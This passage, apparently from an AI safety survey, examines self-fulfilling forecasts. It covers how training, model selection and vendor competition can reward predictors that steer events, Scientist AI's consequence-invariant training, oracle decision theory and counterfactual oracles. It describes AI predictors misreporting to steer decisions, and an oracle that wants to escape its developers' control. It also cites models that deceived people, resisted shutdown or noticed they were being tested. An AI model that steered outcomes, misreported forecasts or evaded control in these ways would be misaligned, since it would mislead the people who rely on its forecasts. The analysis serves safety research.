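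FutureWorld is different because its model forecasts events that haven't happened yet. At 20:00 each day, the system gives the model a batch of questions expected to resolve the next day. The model searches the web and gives a probability for each. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the rewards, and updates the model. Han and colleagues trained three open-source models this way, and their accuracy and calibration improved over successive rounds.

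This timing would allow steering if the forecasts had an audience, but FutureWorld stores them until the outcomes arrive, so they influence nobody. Many of its questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F, also leave little room for influence. Even if the forecasts had an audience, comparing them only with one another would not favor steering, because the system records a single outcome for all the forecasts it generates on a question. The risk would be greater if a company sent different forecasts of a share price to different customers and rewarded each forecast based on what its recipients then did.

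Han and colleagues also describe a live system from UniPat AI that uses a rubric to reward the quality of the model's reasoning. The reward doesn't depend on the outcome, so changing the outcome doesn't increase it.

None of these systems, as described, rewards a forecast for changing the event it predicts. But there are good reasons to move toward training on live questions. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that a model may have seen the answers to old questions in its training data, or may find them in search results published after the event. Live questions largely avoid this problem. The survey also lists feedback between deployed forecasts and their outcomes as a problem for future research.

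### When an outer loop does the selecting

A developer can train every model with a stop-gradient and still reward steering when deciding which models to keep. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that this happens if a search over hyperparameters (training settings such as the size of each update) ranks the settings by the resulting predictor's total score.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this with population-based training in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). This method trains many models side by side, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and then makes small random changes to the models' hyperparameters.

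In the simplest experiment, a model predicts two random quantities that both average zero. Under squared error, the best forecast for each is zero. But if the model forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. Such a forecast raises the current loss by at least 0.25 on average but lowers the loss later. Models trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never made this trade, while populations of models under selection often did, especially large populations.

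The second experiment was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each model played against its own previous move. Defecting raised the current reward by half a point but lowered the next one by a full point. Training counted only the current reward, and the models were supposed to ignore a move's effect on later rewards, so cooperation counted as a failure. Ordinary training taught the models to defect every time, but population-based training often taught them to cooperate.

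Population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected after every round, so the cooperation can't be explained just by selection looking further ahead than training does. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a model that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and so is receiving the benefit when selection takes place. To support this, they ran Q-learning with no outer loop. In three of five runs, the model kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time because its current move was correlated with the previous one.

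Their proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each model to a different copy of the environment after every round, so if a model makes the next round easier, a competitor benefits. In most cases, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training. But with only ten models and selection after every round, they still saw cooperation up to 20% of the time.

The remedy failed in the more realistic simulation, a news recommender. Its simulated users become more interested in whatever topics they see, and they use the service more often the better it matches their interests. Population-based training improved the recommenders' accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The user base typically shrank to a single type of user. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, population-based training produced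 less drift than ordinary training at the same accuracy.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) repeated the recommender simulation and found out more about why context swapping fails. Swapping slows learning at first, so users' tastes change less. Later it makes the recommenders more accurate, and accurate recommenders show people the same topics more often, so tastes end up changing more than they would have without swapping. They add that each model eventually returns to the same environments, so swapping weakens the incentive to steer but doesn't remove it.

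They instead select recommenders by the clicks each would have received if its recommendations had not changed users' tastes. One version keeps tastes fixed at their starting values, and another simulates how they would have developed under random recommendations. Selecting this way slowed the drift without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and it added less than 15% to the training time.

Some drift remained with this score. Even random recommendations caused some, because users in the simulation always grow more interested in what they see. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if its unintended effects are also harmless.

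Both studies used small neural networks and simulated users, and Krueger and colleagues deliberately made steering possible in their environments. The results show that selection can undo what a training rule was meant to achieve, but they don't show how often this happens in commercial systems.

### Choosing products by their error after deployment

A company can get the same effect without a special training method. It might release several versions of a forecaster to different customers, compare their errors after a month, and keep the one with the lowest error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe methods that find the performative optimum in a similar way, by deploying slightly altered models and moving toward those with lower loss. The company may only want the most accurate version, but the measured error includes each version's effect on events.

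*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a hospital example of how harmful steering could be. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. The optimal forecast is 70%, because that is the highest forecast that doesn't trigger the extra care.

Suppose the hospital tries one version that forecasts 70% for these patients and another that forecasts 71%. Under the 70% version, 90% of them die and the expected squared loss is 0.13. Under the 71% version, only 20% die, but the loss is 0.42. If the hospital keeps the version with the lower loss, it keeps the one that leads to far more deaths. This can happen even if the developers trained neither version to steer, since the one-point difference could come from chance.

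Hudson also says that economic competition can lead to steering. Suppose two vendors sell fundraising forecasts to separate groups of charities. One vendor's model honestly forecasts 60%, and the other's overconfidently forecasts 80%. If each charity's donors see only the forecast that charity bought, the overconfident vendor has the lower average squared error, so charities that compare vendors on that measure would move to it.

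Competition has a different effect when all the forecasters share one outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues analyze a simplified prediction market whose public forecast is a weighted average of the traders' forecasts. If each trader has little weight, none can move the event much, and the market settles close to a fixed point. In the fundraising example, ten equally weighted traders would all forecast about 60.7% (calculated from the squared-error formula), compared with 80% for a single forecaster. Hudson's remedy also rewards predictors for beating each other on the same event, so a change in the event that helps all of them equally gives none of them an advantage.

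### How strong the pressure is

Selection on deployed error can favor a steering model only if its lower loss can be distinguished from chance. In the fundraising example, steering lowers the expected loss by 0.008, but the loss on a single forecast varies much more, from 0.04 to 0.64 when the forecast is 80%. A developer would need about 5,500 forecasts from each model before the expected gain exceeded two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck.

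The table gives the same calculation for other levels of influence. The honest forecast is always 60%, and each forecast concerns a separate event. The last column shows how many forecasts the developer would need to notice, by the same threshold, that the steering model's forecasts are too high. (All figures in this part are arithmetic on the invented example.)

| Influence | Optimal forecast | Reduction in loss | Forecasts per model to detect the lower loss | Forecasts to detect the overstatement |
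|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.25% | 0.000125 | 5.6 million | 7,600 |
| 0.25 | 65% | 0.00125 | 79,000 | 675 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 0.008 | 5,500 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.04 | 420 | 16 |

When influence is weak, the gain shrinks with the square of the influence, and the number of forecasts needed grows with the inverse square of the gain. Halving a weak influence therefore multiplies the number of forecasts needed by at least sixteen. The pressure to steer also drops if the model can influence only some of its questions. If it influences one in ten and gives honest forecasts of 60% on the rest, the number of forecasts needed rises from 5,500 to about 160,000.

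Judging by these numbers, selection would rarely favor steering in a small forecasting service, but a large platform could collect enough forecasts quickly. Even FutureWorld, a research project, keeps 500 questions a day, so a model that forecast all of them would reach 5,500 forecasts in eleven days. However, few of those questions have outcomes that the model could influence.

Selection can also have an effect long before the difference is statistically clear. With 100 forecasts from each model, the 80% model has about a 61% chance of showing the lower average loss, and with 1,000 forecasts the chance is about 80%. A developer who keeps whichever model has the lower loss would favor steering more often than not. Developers do compare models on small margins. For example, Afifi and colleagues report that their model beat Claude Opus 4.5, 0.254 to 0.256, on a variant of the Brier score over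 265 questions. The gain from steering in the fundraising example is four times that margin.

The last column of the table supports the defenders of stability. At an influence of 0.4, a developer who checks whether events forecast at 80% really happen 80% of the time would detect the miscalibration after about 60 forecasts. Detecting the lower loss from steering would take about ninety times as many. A developer who rejects miscalibrated models would therefore usually catch this kind of steering before selection had favored it much. The developer has to check high and low forecasts separately, because with positive feedback their errors have opposite signs and could cancel in an overall average.

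Calibration checks don't help when there are several fixed points. Suppose an event would have a 30% chance of happening if the model forecast 30%, and a 90% chance if it forecast 90%. Both forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, but their expected squared errors would be 0.21 and 0.09. A developer comparing errors in deployment would need only about 25 forecasts from each model to see a clear difference. Selection would then favor the model that forecasts 90%, even if the event were a bank run. This selection pressure is much stronger than in the fundraising example, and the developer would see nothing wrong with the winning model's accuracy.

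The hospital example also involves strong pressure, because a tiny change in the forecast changes the patient's treatment. The gap in loss is 0.29, which is large enough to notice after a few patients. A calibration check would reveal the problem in this case, since 90% of the patients die after a forecast of 70%.

### What it costs to close these routes

Developers can reply that they choose how to train and select their models, so they can avoid rewarding steering. The simplest option is to train and test only on questions that have already been resolved. This rules out any reward for influence, but it brings back the risk of leaked answers that Xu and colleagues describe. It also gives the developer no direct evidence of how people react to the model's own forecasts.

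In live training, a developer could take the slope of each observed score, as ordinary supervised learning does. This is harder with a language model that searches the web, reasons, and then gives a probability, because the score doesn't vary smoothly with the words it writes. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest adapting decoupled approval, a reinforcement learning method that evaluates a different action from the one the system takes. A forecasting version could generate two independent forecasts for each question, publish one, and score the other against the outcome. The scored forecast couldn't have caused the outcome, so training would not reward it for steering. This would require an extra forecast for every question.

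When choosing between models, a developer can run a new one without publishing its forecasts and score it on the same events as the published one. The unpublished model can't influence those events, so this test favors only accuracy. If the published forecast is 60%, an unpublished forecast of 80% has an expected loss 0.04 higher, and the developer would need only about 100 events to see that the new model is worse.

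But a silent test can't show how the new model would affect people, so a hospital would still need a randomized trial like the one van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend. The hospital could then choose between versions by survival instead of forecast error, which would favor the 71% version in Hudson's example. This would deliberately reward a model for its influence, so the hospital could no longer claim that nothing in the process selects for steering.

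The score that Farquhar and colleagues propose depends on an estimate of how people would have changed without the system. They could calculate this in their simulation because they had written the rules for how users' tastes develop. They note that experiments alone generally can't identify such effects in real users over more than one step, so a company would have to rely on a model of its users or on further assumptions.

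Of the ways steering can be rewarded, competition between vendors is the hardest for a developer to prevent alone. In the fundraising example, a vendor that refuses to select predictors by their error after deployment would have a loss about 3% higher than its overconfident rival's, and could lose customers. Customers could correct this by checking calibration before comparing losses, and the overconfident vendor would fail that check after about 60 forecasts. But if several different forecasts would each come true if published, customers would find both vendors well calibrated and still prefer the one whose forecasts made events more certain.

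## Whether a predictor trained on fixed data stays indifferent to its influence

If a developer does close these routes, the predictor learns only from events that are already over, and nobody chooses between versions by how they perform after release. Steering has therefore never lowered the predictor's loss. The predictor might still steer once people start acting on its forecasts, because training on past events doesn't determine how a model will behave in a situation those events didn't include.

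LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the worry with a footballer who plays for Brazil and tries to predict World Cup results. He can make sure he is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues' system, which separates a Predictor from the code that decides what to publish. LawZero argues that a predictor has no incentive to make its predictions come true if no training signal ever depended on the consequences of its output.

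### What consequence-invariant training forbids

The Predictor in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* learns from a fixed dataset of statements. A preparatory step labels each statement as either an observed fact or a record that somebody said something, so "the Earth is flat" enters the data only as the fact that a certain source wrote it. The labels are meant to stop the Predictor from imitating people, who often write to persuade. The training target for each question is the probability that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would give after seeing this dataset. That probability can be wrong if there is too little data, but it doesn't depend on what anyone wants to happen.

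Consequence-invariant training means that no part of training rewards or penalizes a Predictor for the consequences of deploying its answers. Bengio and colleagues apply this to the objective, the update rule and the choice of which saved version to keep. It covers consequences that developers predict or desire as well as those they observe. The rule forbids both reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and comparing saved versions by their error after release.

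The Predictor can still be asked about consequences. For example, training can penalize it for misjudging how likely a bank run is after a forecast is published, but not because a run took place.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) says that a predictor that ignores its own influence will make systematic errors, while one that takes it into account may select answers that make themselves true. Its solution is to train only on hypothetical questions of the form "if you were to answer q, how likely would the event be?" In the fundraising example, the right answer is 68% if q is 80%, and 60% if q is 60%. Each question has one right answer, so the Predictor has nothing to choose. But nobody observes what would have followed a forecast that was never published, and the paper calls the accurate evaluation of these answers an open problem.

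Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the rule, based on symmetry. Imagine a fair coin that someone will flip after the forecast is published. If we swap heads and tails throughout the future and leave the past unchanged, an honest predictor has no grounds for treating the two versions differently. Let σ be any relabeling of this kind, one that preserves the past and all prior probabilities, and let σQ be the predictor Q with its answers relabeled to match. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every σ,

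J(σQ) = J(Q) and Pr(σQ₂ | σQ₁) = Pr(Q₂ | Q₁)

where J is the training loss and Pr(Q₂ | Q₁) is the probability that one update turns Q₁ into Q₂. A training rule that favored futures in which the coin lands heads would break the symmetry.

The main example is a point on a line that moves one step left or right at a time. The published forecast influences the direction, and any forecast between 25% and 75% comes true. A predictor that treats left and right symmetrically can't drive the point toward position 5 from both sides, because it would have to pull just as strongly toward −5. But it could hold the point at zero, since zero is its own mirror image.

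The same symmetry would allow a predictor to push the point further from zero on whichever side it is already on (derived from the paper's condition). This would make each step easier to predict. Swapping heads and tails doesn't reveal a preference for predictable outcomes, because that preference treats both alike. The verbal rule does forbid rewarding this preference, so it is the more important safeguard here. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relation between the verbal and mathematical versions to future work, and concede that the mathematical one is hard to verify from a system's behavior.

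Both versions cover a single training run, but developers may add the observed consequences of an earlier Predictor's forecasts to the dataset for a later run. If the new records include the forecast that people saw, the later Predictor can learn how people react. Otherwise, the series of runs amounts to ordinary retraining, which in the bank example ends at 10% or 90% depending on where it starts.

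### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

Training could also produce a steering predictor by accident. In Scientist AI, such a predictor could do harm through its risk estimates, because the Guardrail relies on them to determine whether to withhold a forecast. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it with the Guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with publishing nothing.

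Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harms usually require many wrong answers that fit together. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users, which requires the Guardrail to misjudge 100 of the chatbot's replies to each user. If 1% of predictors would make any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction of predictors that made them all would be 10^−20,000. They present this only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

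That number is tiny almost entirely because the errors are assumed to be independent. But a single network answers all 10,000 questions, and if it underrates one kind of psychological harm, it is likely to do so for every user. If one such flaw caused all the errors, and 1% of predictors had it, then 1% of predictors would be dangerous.

The theorem itself sorts predictors into narrow bands by their training loss and uses two quantities:

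- R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when networks are drawn at random, as they are at the start of training.
- C is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction within a band.

At every step of training,

probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

For example, if at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the probability that the Predictor is dangerous is at most 0.1%. This follows because the Predictor's loss always falls into some band, and the probability of danger within each band is at most C × R. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't be higher than C × R either.

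The safety claim therefore depends on how small R and C are, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. A randomly initialized network is almost certainly incompetent, so its harmlessness is little evidence that a trained one is harmless. R has to be small even among the very rare random networks that predict as well as a trained network.

An appendix argues for this with geometry. Suppose, with invented figures, that a predictor's errors can point in 10,000 independent directions, of which 100 matter for the harm. If all directions are equally likely, about 1% of the total squared error will fall in those 100. If a predictor is dangerous only when at least 10% falls there, the paper's formula puts the fraction of predictors that are dangerous below 10^−313.

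This estimate fails if the loss barely penalizes harmful errors, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Errors about unpublished forecasts could easily be of this kind, because few records contradict them. The paper requires training to give a minimum weight to questions about harm, which would help if developers could tell how far the Predictor's answers are from the ideal ones. But developers generally can't calculate the ideal answers exactly, so some errors could go unnoticed.

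The case for a small C is that no training signal favors dangerous predictors. Training could still favor them by accident if they shared some property that affects learning, such as the shape of the loss around them. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether such properties predict danger among predictors with similar losses. A strong correlation would be a warning sign.

### What the theorem leaves out

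The theorem limits the probability that a predictor is dangerous, but it doesn't show that the predictor is indifferent to its influence. A Predictor that announced 80% for every campaign whose honest forecast is 60% would be steering, but it wouldn't count as dangerous if the specified harm were a pandemic. The argument that dangerous predictors are rare is also weaker when a few errors are enough to cause the harm. To cause a bank run, a Predictor might need only one forecast that alarms depositors and one risk estimate that gets that forecast past the Guardrail.

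Bengio and colleagues exclude several other sources of harm:

- people who misuse an honest Predictor
- honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
- malicious queries, and datasets that someone has designed to steer the result
- agents built on top of the Predictor, and several Predictors that interact

They also measure danger by the ideal Bayesian reasoner's estimates, not by what would really happen. If the dataset doesn't reveal a hazard, a Predictor that causes it can count as safe. They must separately assume that an ideal Predictor would be safe behind the Guardrail over a whole series of forecasts.

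One objection to the part the paper does cover is that a capable network might develop its own goals, however neutral its training was. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would still have to make the coordinated errors, so the bound already includes this case. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out.

Another objection is that a network may contain information that its answers don't reveal. Proponents of this design reply that part of the system has to propose explanations in ordinary language, and the Predictor then evaluates their steps. An explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should produce inconsistent probabilities, which training penalizes. They concede that this is a partial solution, because a network could have beliefs that it never puts into words.

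They also give a simpler result for readers who doubt that C is small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the ideal reasoner, so it becomes safe if the ideal reasoner is. The result doesn't cover how a Predictor behaves before it gets there, which is when people would use it.

LawZero tells general readers that this training "does not produce a schemer". The theorem supports only a weaker claim, that a dangerous Predictor is unlikely if both quantities are small.

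### What past data leave open

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Hudson and Treutlein are less confident that a neutral training signal produces a neutral predictor. They consider an oracle trained on historical data that its own forecasts never affected. Several policies would fit the data equally well and would behave differently only once the oracle's forecasts could affect outcomes.

The table compares three of them, using an invented figure of 50% for the fundraising campaign's chance of success if nobody saw a forecast. The other figures follow by arithmetic.

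| What the model learned to do | Forecast for a past event with a 60% chance | Forecast for the campaign | Campaign's chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast | 60% | 50% | 56% |
| Report the probability that is true once announced | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Announce whatever has the best expected score | 60% | 80% | 68% |

All three models have the same loss on the past event, so neither the training loss nor a test on other past events can distinguish them.

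An oracle could also try to be accurate over all the questions it will ever answer, which would give it a reason to attract many easy ones. It could try to minimize its total error, which would give it a reason to avoid being asked anything. Or it could aim to be right in hindsight, in which case it would use any later opportunity to make its forecast come true, as the footballer does. Past data contain no opportunities to do any of these things, so these policies would also fit the data.

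Hudson and Treutlein give a reason to expect honesty. A model that reports its estimate and a model that maximizes its score both have to estimate the probability. The second model also has to work out which report would score best, and in training that report is always its estimate. If training favors simpler solutions, it should favor the honest model.

Honesty in this sense is weaker than indifference to influence. An honest model may still take its influence into account to find a forecast that comes true, and then something has to determine which such forecast it finds. Hudson and Treutlein think the safest kind of oracle is one that ignores its influence altogether, but they consider it unlikely to arise by default and know of no training method that makes it more likely.

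A commenter objected that oracles would obviously be myopic by default, treating each forecast in isolation. A co-author agreed that this was more likely than not, but replied that nothing in training encourages it and nobody could yet test for it. Even a myopic oracle can have a reason to steer the outcome, because an 80% forecast for the campaign improves its score on that same question.

The hypothetical questions in Scientist AI's training address this problem. A model that has learned the right answer to "what if you announced 80%?" gives 68%, whatever it would have announced otherwise. In theory, the training target covers every possible question, so only one policy fits it perfectly, but developers can train on only a limited number of questions and lack reliable answers for many of them. The Predictor's answers to the remaining questions depend on how it generalizes, which is the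 uncertainty Hudson and Treutlein describe.

### Self-fulfilling answers without reward or self-knowledge

A capable model can learn about self-fulfilling forecasts without having made one, because ordinary text describes bank runs, placebo effects and stock tips that move prices. From these examples, it can infer that its own published forecast might help bring about what it predicts. Scientist AI relies on this knowledge, because its Predictor has to predict what each possible announcement would lead to.

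Information about self-fulfilling forecasts doesn't by itself give a predictor an incentive to make them. But a predictor can produce them without that incentive, even if it has no information about its own existence.

A predictor with no concept of itself can still make a self-fulfilling forecast. Suppose its data describe a well-known forecasting system whose predictions usually come true, and a newspaper will soon publish that system's forecast of the chance of a run on a bank. To estimate this chance, the predictor has to guess that forecast. If it guesses 40%, the reaction function from the earlier bank example gives a 35.5% chance of a run. The system's forecast would then be wrong, which is unlikely given its record. The predictor therefore revises its guess until the forecast matches the resulting chance of a run, at 10% or 90%. If the system is the predictor itself, this forecast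 is self-fulfilling.

This isn't certain to happen, because revising one part of the story may make another part less plausible, or the predictor may stop at a rough guess. But a story in which the trusted forecast comes true will be among the most plausible, so a thorough search is likely to find it.

A predictor that simulates itself in detail can reach the same result as repeated retraining. Its simulation contains a simpler predictor, which simulates a simpler one still, until the last runs out of computing power and gives a crude answer. Each level above then predicts what would happen if people read the answer from the level below, which is the same calculation as one round of retraining. In the bank example, a crude answer below 60% leads toward a prediction of 10% and one above 60% leads toward 90%, so an arbitrary answer at the lowest level determines whether the bank is likely to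 survive.

Several predictors can produce a self-fulfilling forecast together. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have an oracle that predicts as though nobody will read its own answer, and that both are asked about semiconductor prices. Each oracle still accounts for the effects of people reading the other's forecast, so the two can only agree on a forecast that comes true once people have read it. Making an oracle ignore its own influence therefore doesn't help much if it accounts for the influence of another oracle like it.

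None of these predictors prefers one outcome to another, so they are indifferent in Bengio and colleagues' sense, but their forecasts can still cause a bank run. Hudson and Treutlein offer the reassurance that people usually won't fulfill a forecast that they will do something harmful to themselves. If an oracle predicts that a company will launch a product and lose money on it, the company can cancel the launch. They note that this doesn't hold when each person gains by acting on the forecast, as when investors sell because they expect prices to fall. Depositors who expect a bank run likewise gain by withdrawing their money.

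### How a predictor treats its own report

If a trained model does maximize its expected score, what it reports depends on which of two decision-theoretic methods it uses to compare possible reports.

A predictor can hold its belief about the event fixed while it compares possible reports, as in Treutlein and Hudson's game between forecast and belief. For example, a fundraising forecaster that expects to announce 80% believes that the campaign has a 68% chance of success, so 68% looks like the better report. Expecting to announce 68% changes its belief again, and it keeps revising until it reaches the fixed point of 60%, where its report matches its belief.

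The forecaster can also treat each possible report as evidence about the event, in which case it chooses the optimum of 80%. Both forecasters have an exact model of how donors react, and both optimize their score. They differ only in whether the probability they assign to the event changes with the report they are considering.

The labels "causal" and "evidential", which philosophers often use for the first and second approaches, can mislead here. A published forecast causes donors to act, so a forecaster that counted this effect would also choose 80%, even if it ignored every other kind of evidence. Hudson and Treutlein use "causal" for an oracle that counts the effects of its own announcement. To get the fixed point, they need what they call a lonely causal decision theory, under which the oracle ignores its influence on other people.

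They use "acausal" only for an oracle that also treats its report as evidence about what similar oracles will report. The distinction matters when many copies of one model are in use. If two copies publish forecasts p₁ and p₂ for the campaign, each with half of the original influence, the chance of success is 0.36 + 0.2p₁ + 0.2p₂. The table, calculated from the loss formula, shows what both copies would announce if each minimized its own squared error.

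| What each copy takes into account | Both announce | Campaign's chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None of its influence | 60% | 60% |
| The effect of its own announcement | 65% | 62% |
| Also that the other copy will announce the same | 80% | 68% |

If 100 copies of a model share the same total influence, copies that consider only their own effect would announce 60.1%, because each has so little influence. Copies that reason about all the copies together would still announce 80%. Spreading a model's influence over many copies therefore removes most of the incentive to steer only if each copy considers just its own effect.

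Acausal reasoning can also undo the protection from myopia. An oracle that cares only about the current question might accept a slightly worse forecast now, because its choice is evidence that past and future copies do the same, which makes the current question easier. Hudson and Treutlein hope that training produces causal oracles by default. But answers to past questions can't show whether it does, because the oracle's reports don't affect those outcomes, and causal and acausal oracles would give the same answers.

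The strongest reply to this line of argument is that a trained predictor may not be maximizing anything. Training searches for a network with a low loss, but the network only has to turn a question into a probability. If it never calculates what its score would be, it has no reason to treat its report as evidence or as anything else. The simplicity argument supports this view, since an honest model can skip the extra work of calculating the score. But a very capable network may learn to reason about its own situation for other purposes and then apply that reasoning to its forecasts.

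### Evidence from trained models

No work on either side of this dispute reports a direct test of whether a model trained on past events would steer events once its forecasts had influence. Bengio and colleagues offer mathematical and informal arguments but no experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that work on the system was under way and that they were evaluating its components at increasing scales. LawZero says that the assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing. A commenter on *Underspecification of Oracle AI* described an experiment, then in progress, to test language models for myopia, but not everyone accepted its definition of myopia.

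In the closest experimental evidence, from Krueger and colleagues, small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never gave up accuracy in one round to make the next one easier. This suggests steering doesn't appear readily when nothing rewards it. But these networks were too simple to reason about their own influence, so the result doesn't address the concern about capable models.

Studies of current language models give some reason to doubt that a predictor would stay indifferent to its influence. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which such models deceived people, resisted being shut down, or noticed that researchers were testing them. But these models had learned from human writing, and many had also been rewarded for pleasing the people who rated their answers. Scientist AI is supposed to avoid both influences, and its Predictor would start from random weights instead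 of an existing language model. The studies show that models can acquire goals their developers didn't intend, but not that a model trained only to match fixed data would do so.

The forecasting models trained on resolved questions are an intermediate case. Their forecasting rewards can't favor steering, but they started as general language models and may have kept other tendencies from that earlier training.

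To look for dangerous predictors, Bengio and colleagues propose that developers train many Predictors from different random starting points, group them by loss, and search each group for ones that underestimate harm in a coordinated way. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would do little to confirm it, because the search might have missed them.

A test of indifference itself could be simpler. Researchers could take a model trained on past events, describe how the fundraising donors react to forecasts, and tell it that the donors will read its forecast. An answer near 60% would suggest honest reporting, one near 80% would suggest score-maximizing, and one near 50% would suggest that the model was predicting what would happen without a forecast. Researchers would need to vary how the donors react, since a model could reach one of these numbers through bad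 arithmetic. They would also have to check the results where people really act on the forecasts, because a model that recognizes an invented case as a test might answer differently.

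## Designs that avoid the influence or use it openly

Nobody can yet verify that a trained predictor is indifferent to its influence, so a designer might prefer an aim that works even if the predictor optimizes for its score. To provide one, some proposals remove the predictor's reward for influencing events, while others accept the influence and direct it toward a declared goal.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

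Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume a pessimistic case, in which an arbitrarily intelligent oracle wants to escape its developers' control and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. They design a counterfactual oracle that would gain nothing by giving that answer.

Each time the oracle answers a question, there is a small probability that the system hides the answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. After an erasure, an automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero, and the developers shut it down before anyone reads what it wrote. The reward is

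R = I · S(F, o)

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle can earn a score only when nobody reads o, and in those cases o can't affect F. Its best answer is therefore the expected value of F given an erasure.

This design has one right answer even when several forecasts would each prove accurate if published. If a bank has a 20% chance of a run without a forecast, the oracle reports 20%, even if publishing a forecast of 10% or 90% would make that forecast accurate.

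Counterfactual oracles also handle warnings better than stable predictors do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dam has a 90% chance of failing if nobody warns its operator, and that each percentage point in the published forecast leads to repairs that cut this chance by 0.8 percentage points. A stable predictor would forecast 50%, the only forecast that matches the chance of failure after the repairs. This forecast is also optimal under squared error. A counterfactual oracle would forecast 90%, and the repairs would then reduce the chance of failure to 18%.

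The 90% forecast is 72 points too high as a prediction of what happens after the warning, so the operator has to know that it describes a world without one. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig objects to asking what would happen if the asker never learned the answer, because that situation no longer exists once they read it. Heitzig prefers to ask what will happen after people read the answer, and to report a set of probabilities if several would be correct once read.

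How much this objection matters depends on who is using the forecast. The dam operator wants to know what will happen without repairs, so the counterfactual answer is useful. A depositor deciding whether to withdraw money needs to know what other depositors will do after reading the same forecast, which the counterfactual answer leaves out.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment with fictional companies, a small neural network learned only from episodes in which its forecast was erased. Its error in those episodes fell to zero, but its published forecasts remained too low. More training couldn't correct them, because the network was already giving the answers that earned the most reward.

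The design also produces little training data. If the system erases one answer in a hundred, 10,000 questions produce only 100 scores. Some questions also require someone to act after an erasure. For example, the system can score a forecast of whether a medical treatment works only if somebody tests the treatment even though nobody read the forecast. The automated scorer must also be impossible to manipulate.

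Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn developers who use several counterfactual oracles not to ask a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is erased. The first oracle's prediction could then account for people reading the second answer, but the developers want to know what would happen if nobody read either one.

The same thing can happen when competing companies each run an oracle and erase answers independently. Suppose the fundraising campaign has a 50% chance of success without any forecast, and that several oracles share the original influence equally. If erasures are rare, each oracle learns to predict a world in which donors read all the other forecasts. Two oracles would each announce about 54%, ten would announce 58.4%, and a hundred would announce 59.8% (arithmetic on the invented example). As the number of oracles grows, their forecasts approach the stable forecast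 of 60%. If a question had several stable forecasts, the problem of choosing between them would return. The companies could avoid this by coordinating to erase all their answers at the same time.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, whose answers people do read but which must choose from a short list of answers considered safe. This limits what the oracle can do but doesn't change what it gains from influencing people. If the list for the bank contained only 10% and 90%, either answer would come true if given, so the oracle could still cause a run. The design works best for questions whose best answer doesn't depend on whether anyone hears it.

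### Forecasts for each possible action

A forecast usually affects events through what its readers do. A designer can therefore have the predictor give a separate forecast for each action a reader might take. In the intensive care example from Hudson, the predictor would report a 90% risk of death without extra care and a 20% risk with it. The doctors could then see that the care helps, which neither a stable nor an optimal single forecast would show.

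Conditional forecasts require a precise description of the actions. Hudson describes a diner who asks how much they would enjoy each restaurant without saying what they would order. A gloomy forecast might lead them to order something cheap, so it could still affect the meal. Conditional forecasts also suit a hospital better than a newspaper read by thousands of depositors, who don't make one decision together.

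The larger problem is that the predictor can now influence which action people take. Hudson illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm. A decision-maker wants to choose whichever of two projects is more likely to succeed. The first has a 50% chance of success and the second has a 25% chance. The predictor receives a logarithmic score for its forecast of whichever project goes ahead.

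If the predictor is honest, the first project goes ahead and the predictor's expected score is −0.693. If it instead claims that the first project has only a 20% chance, the second goes ahead and nobody discovers the lie, because the first is never tried. The predictor's expected score rises to −0.562 because its forecast for the second project is honest and that project's outcome is easier to predict.

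Othman and Sandholm proved that this problem affects every symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that doesn't treat some outcomes as better than others. With a single predictor, no such rule can guarantee that the decision-maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth. In the hospital example, the predictor would do best by claiming that patients are even more likely to die with extra care. The doctors would then withhold it and 90% of the patients would die, but the predictor's expected squared loss would be 0.09 instead of 0.16.

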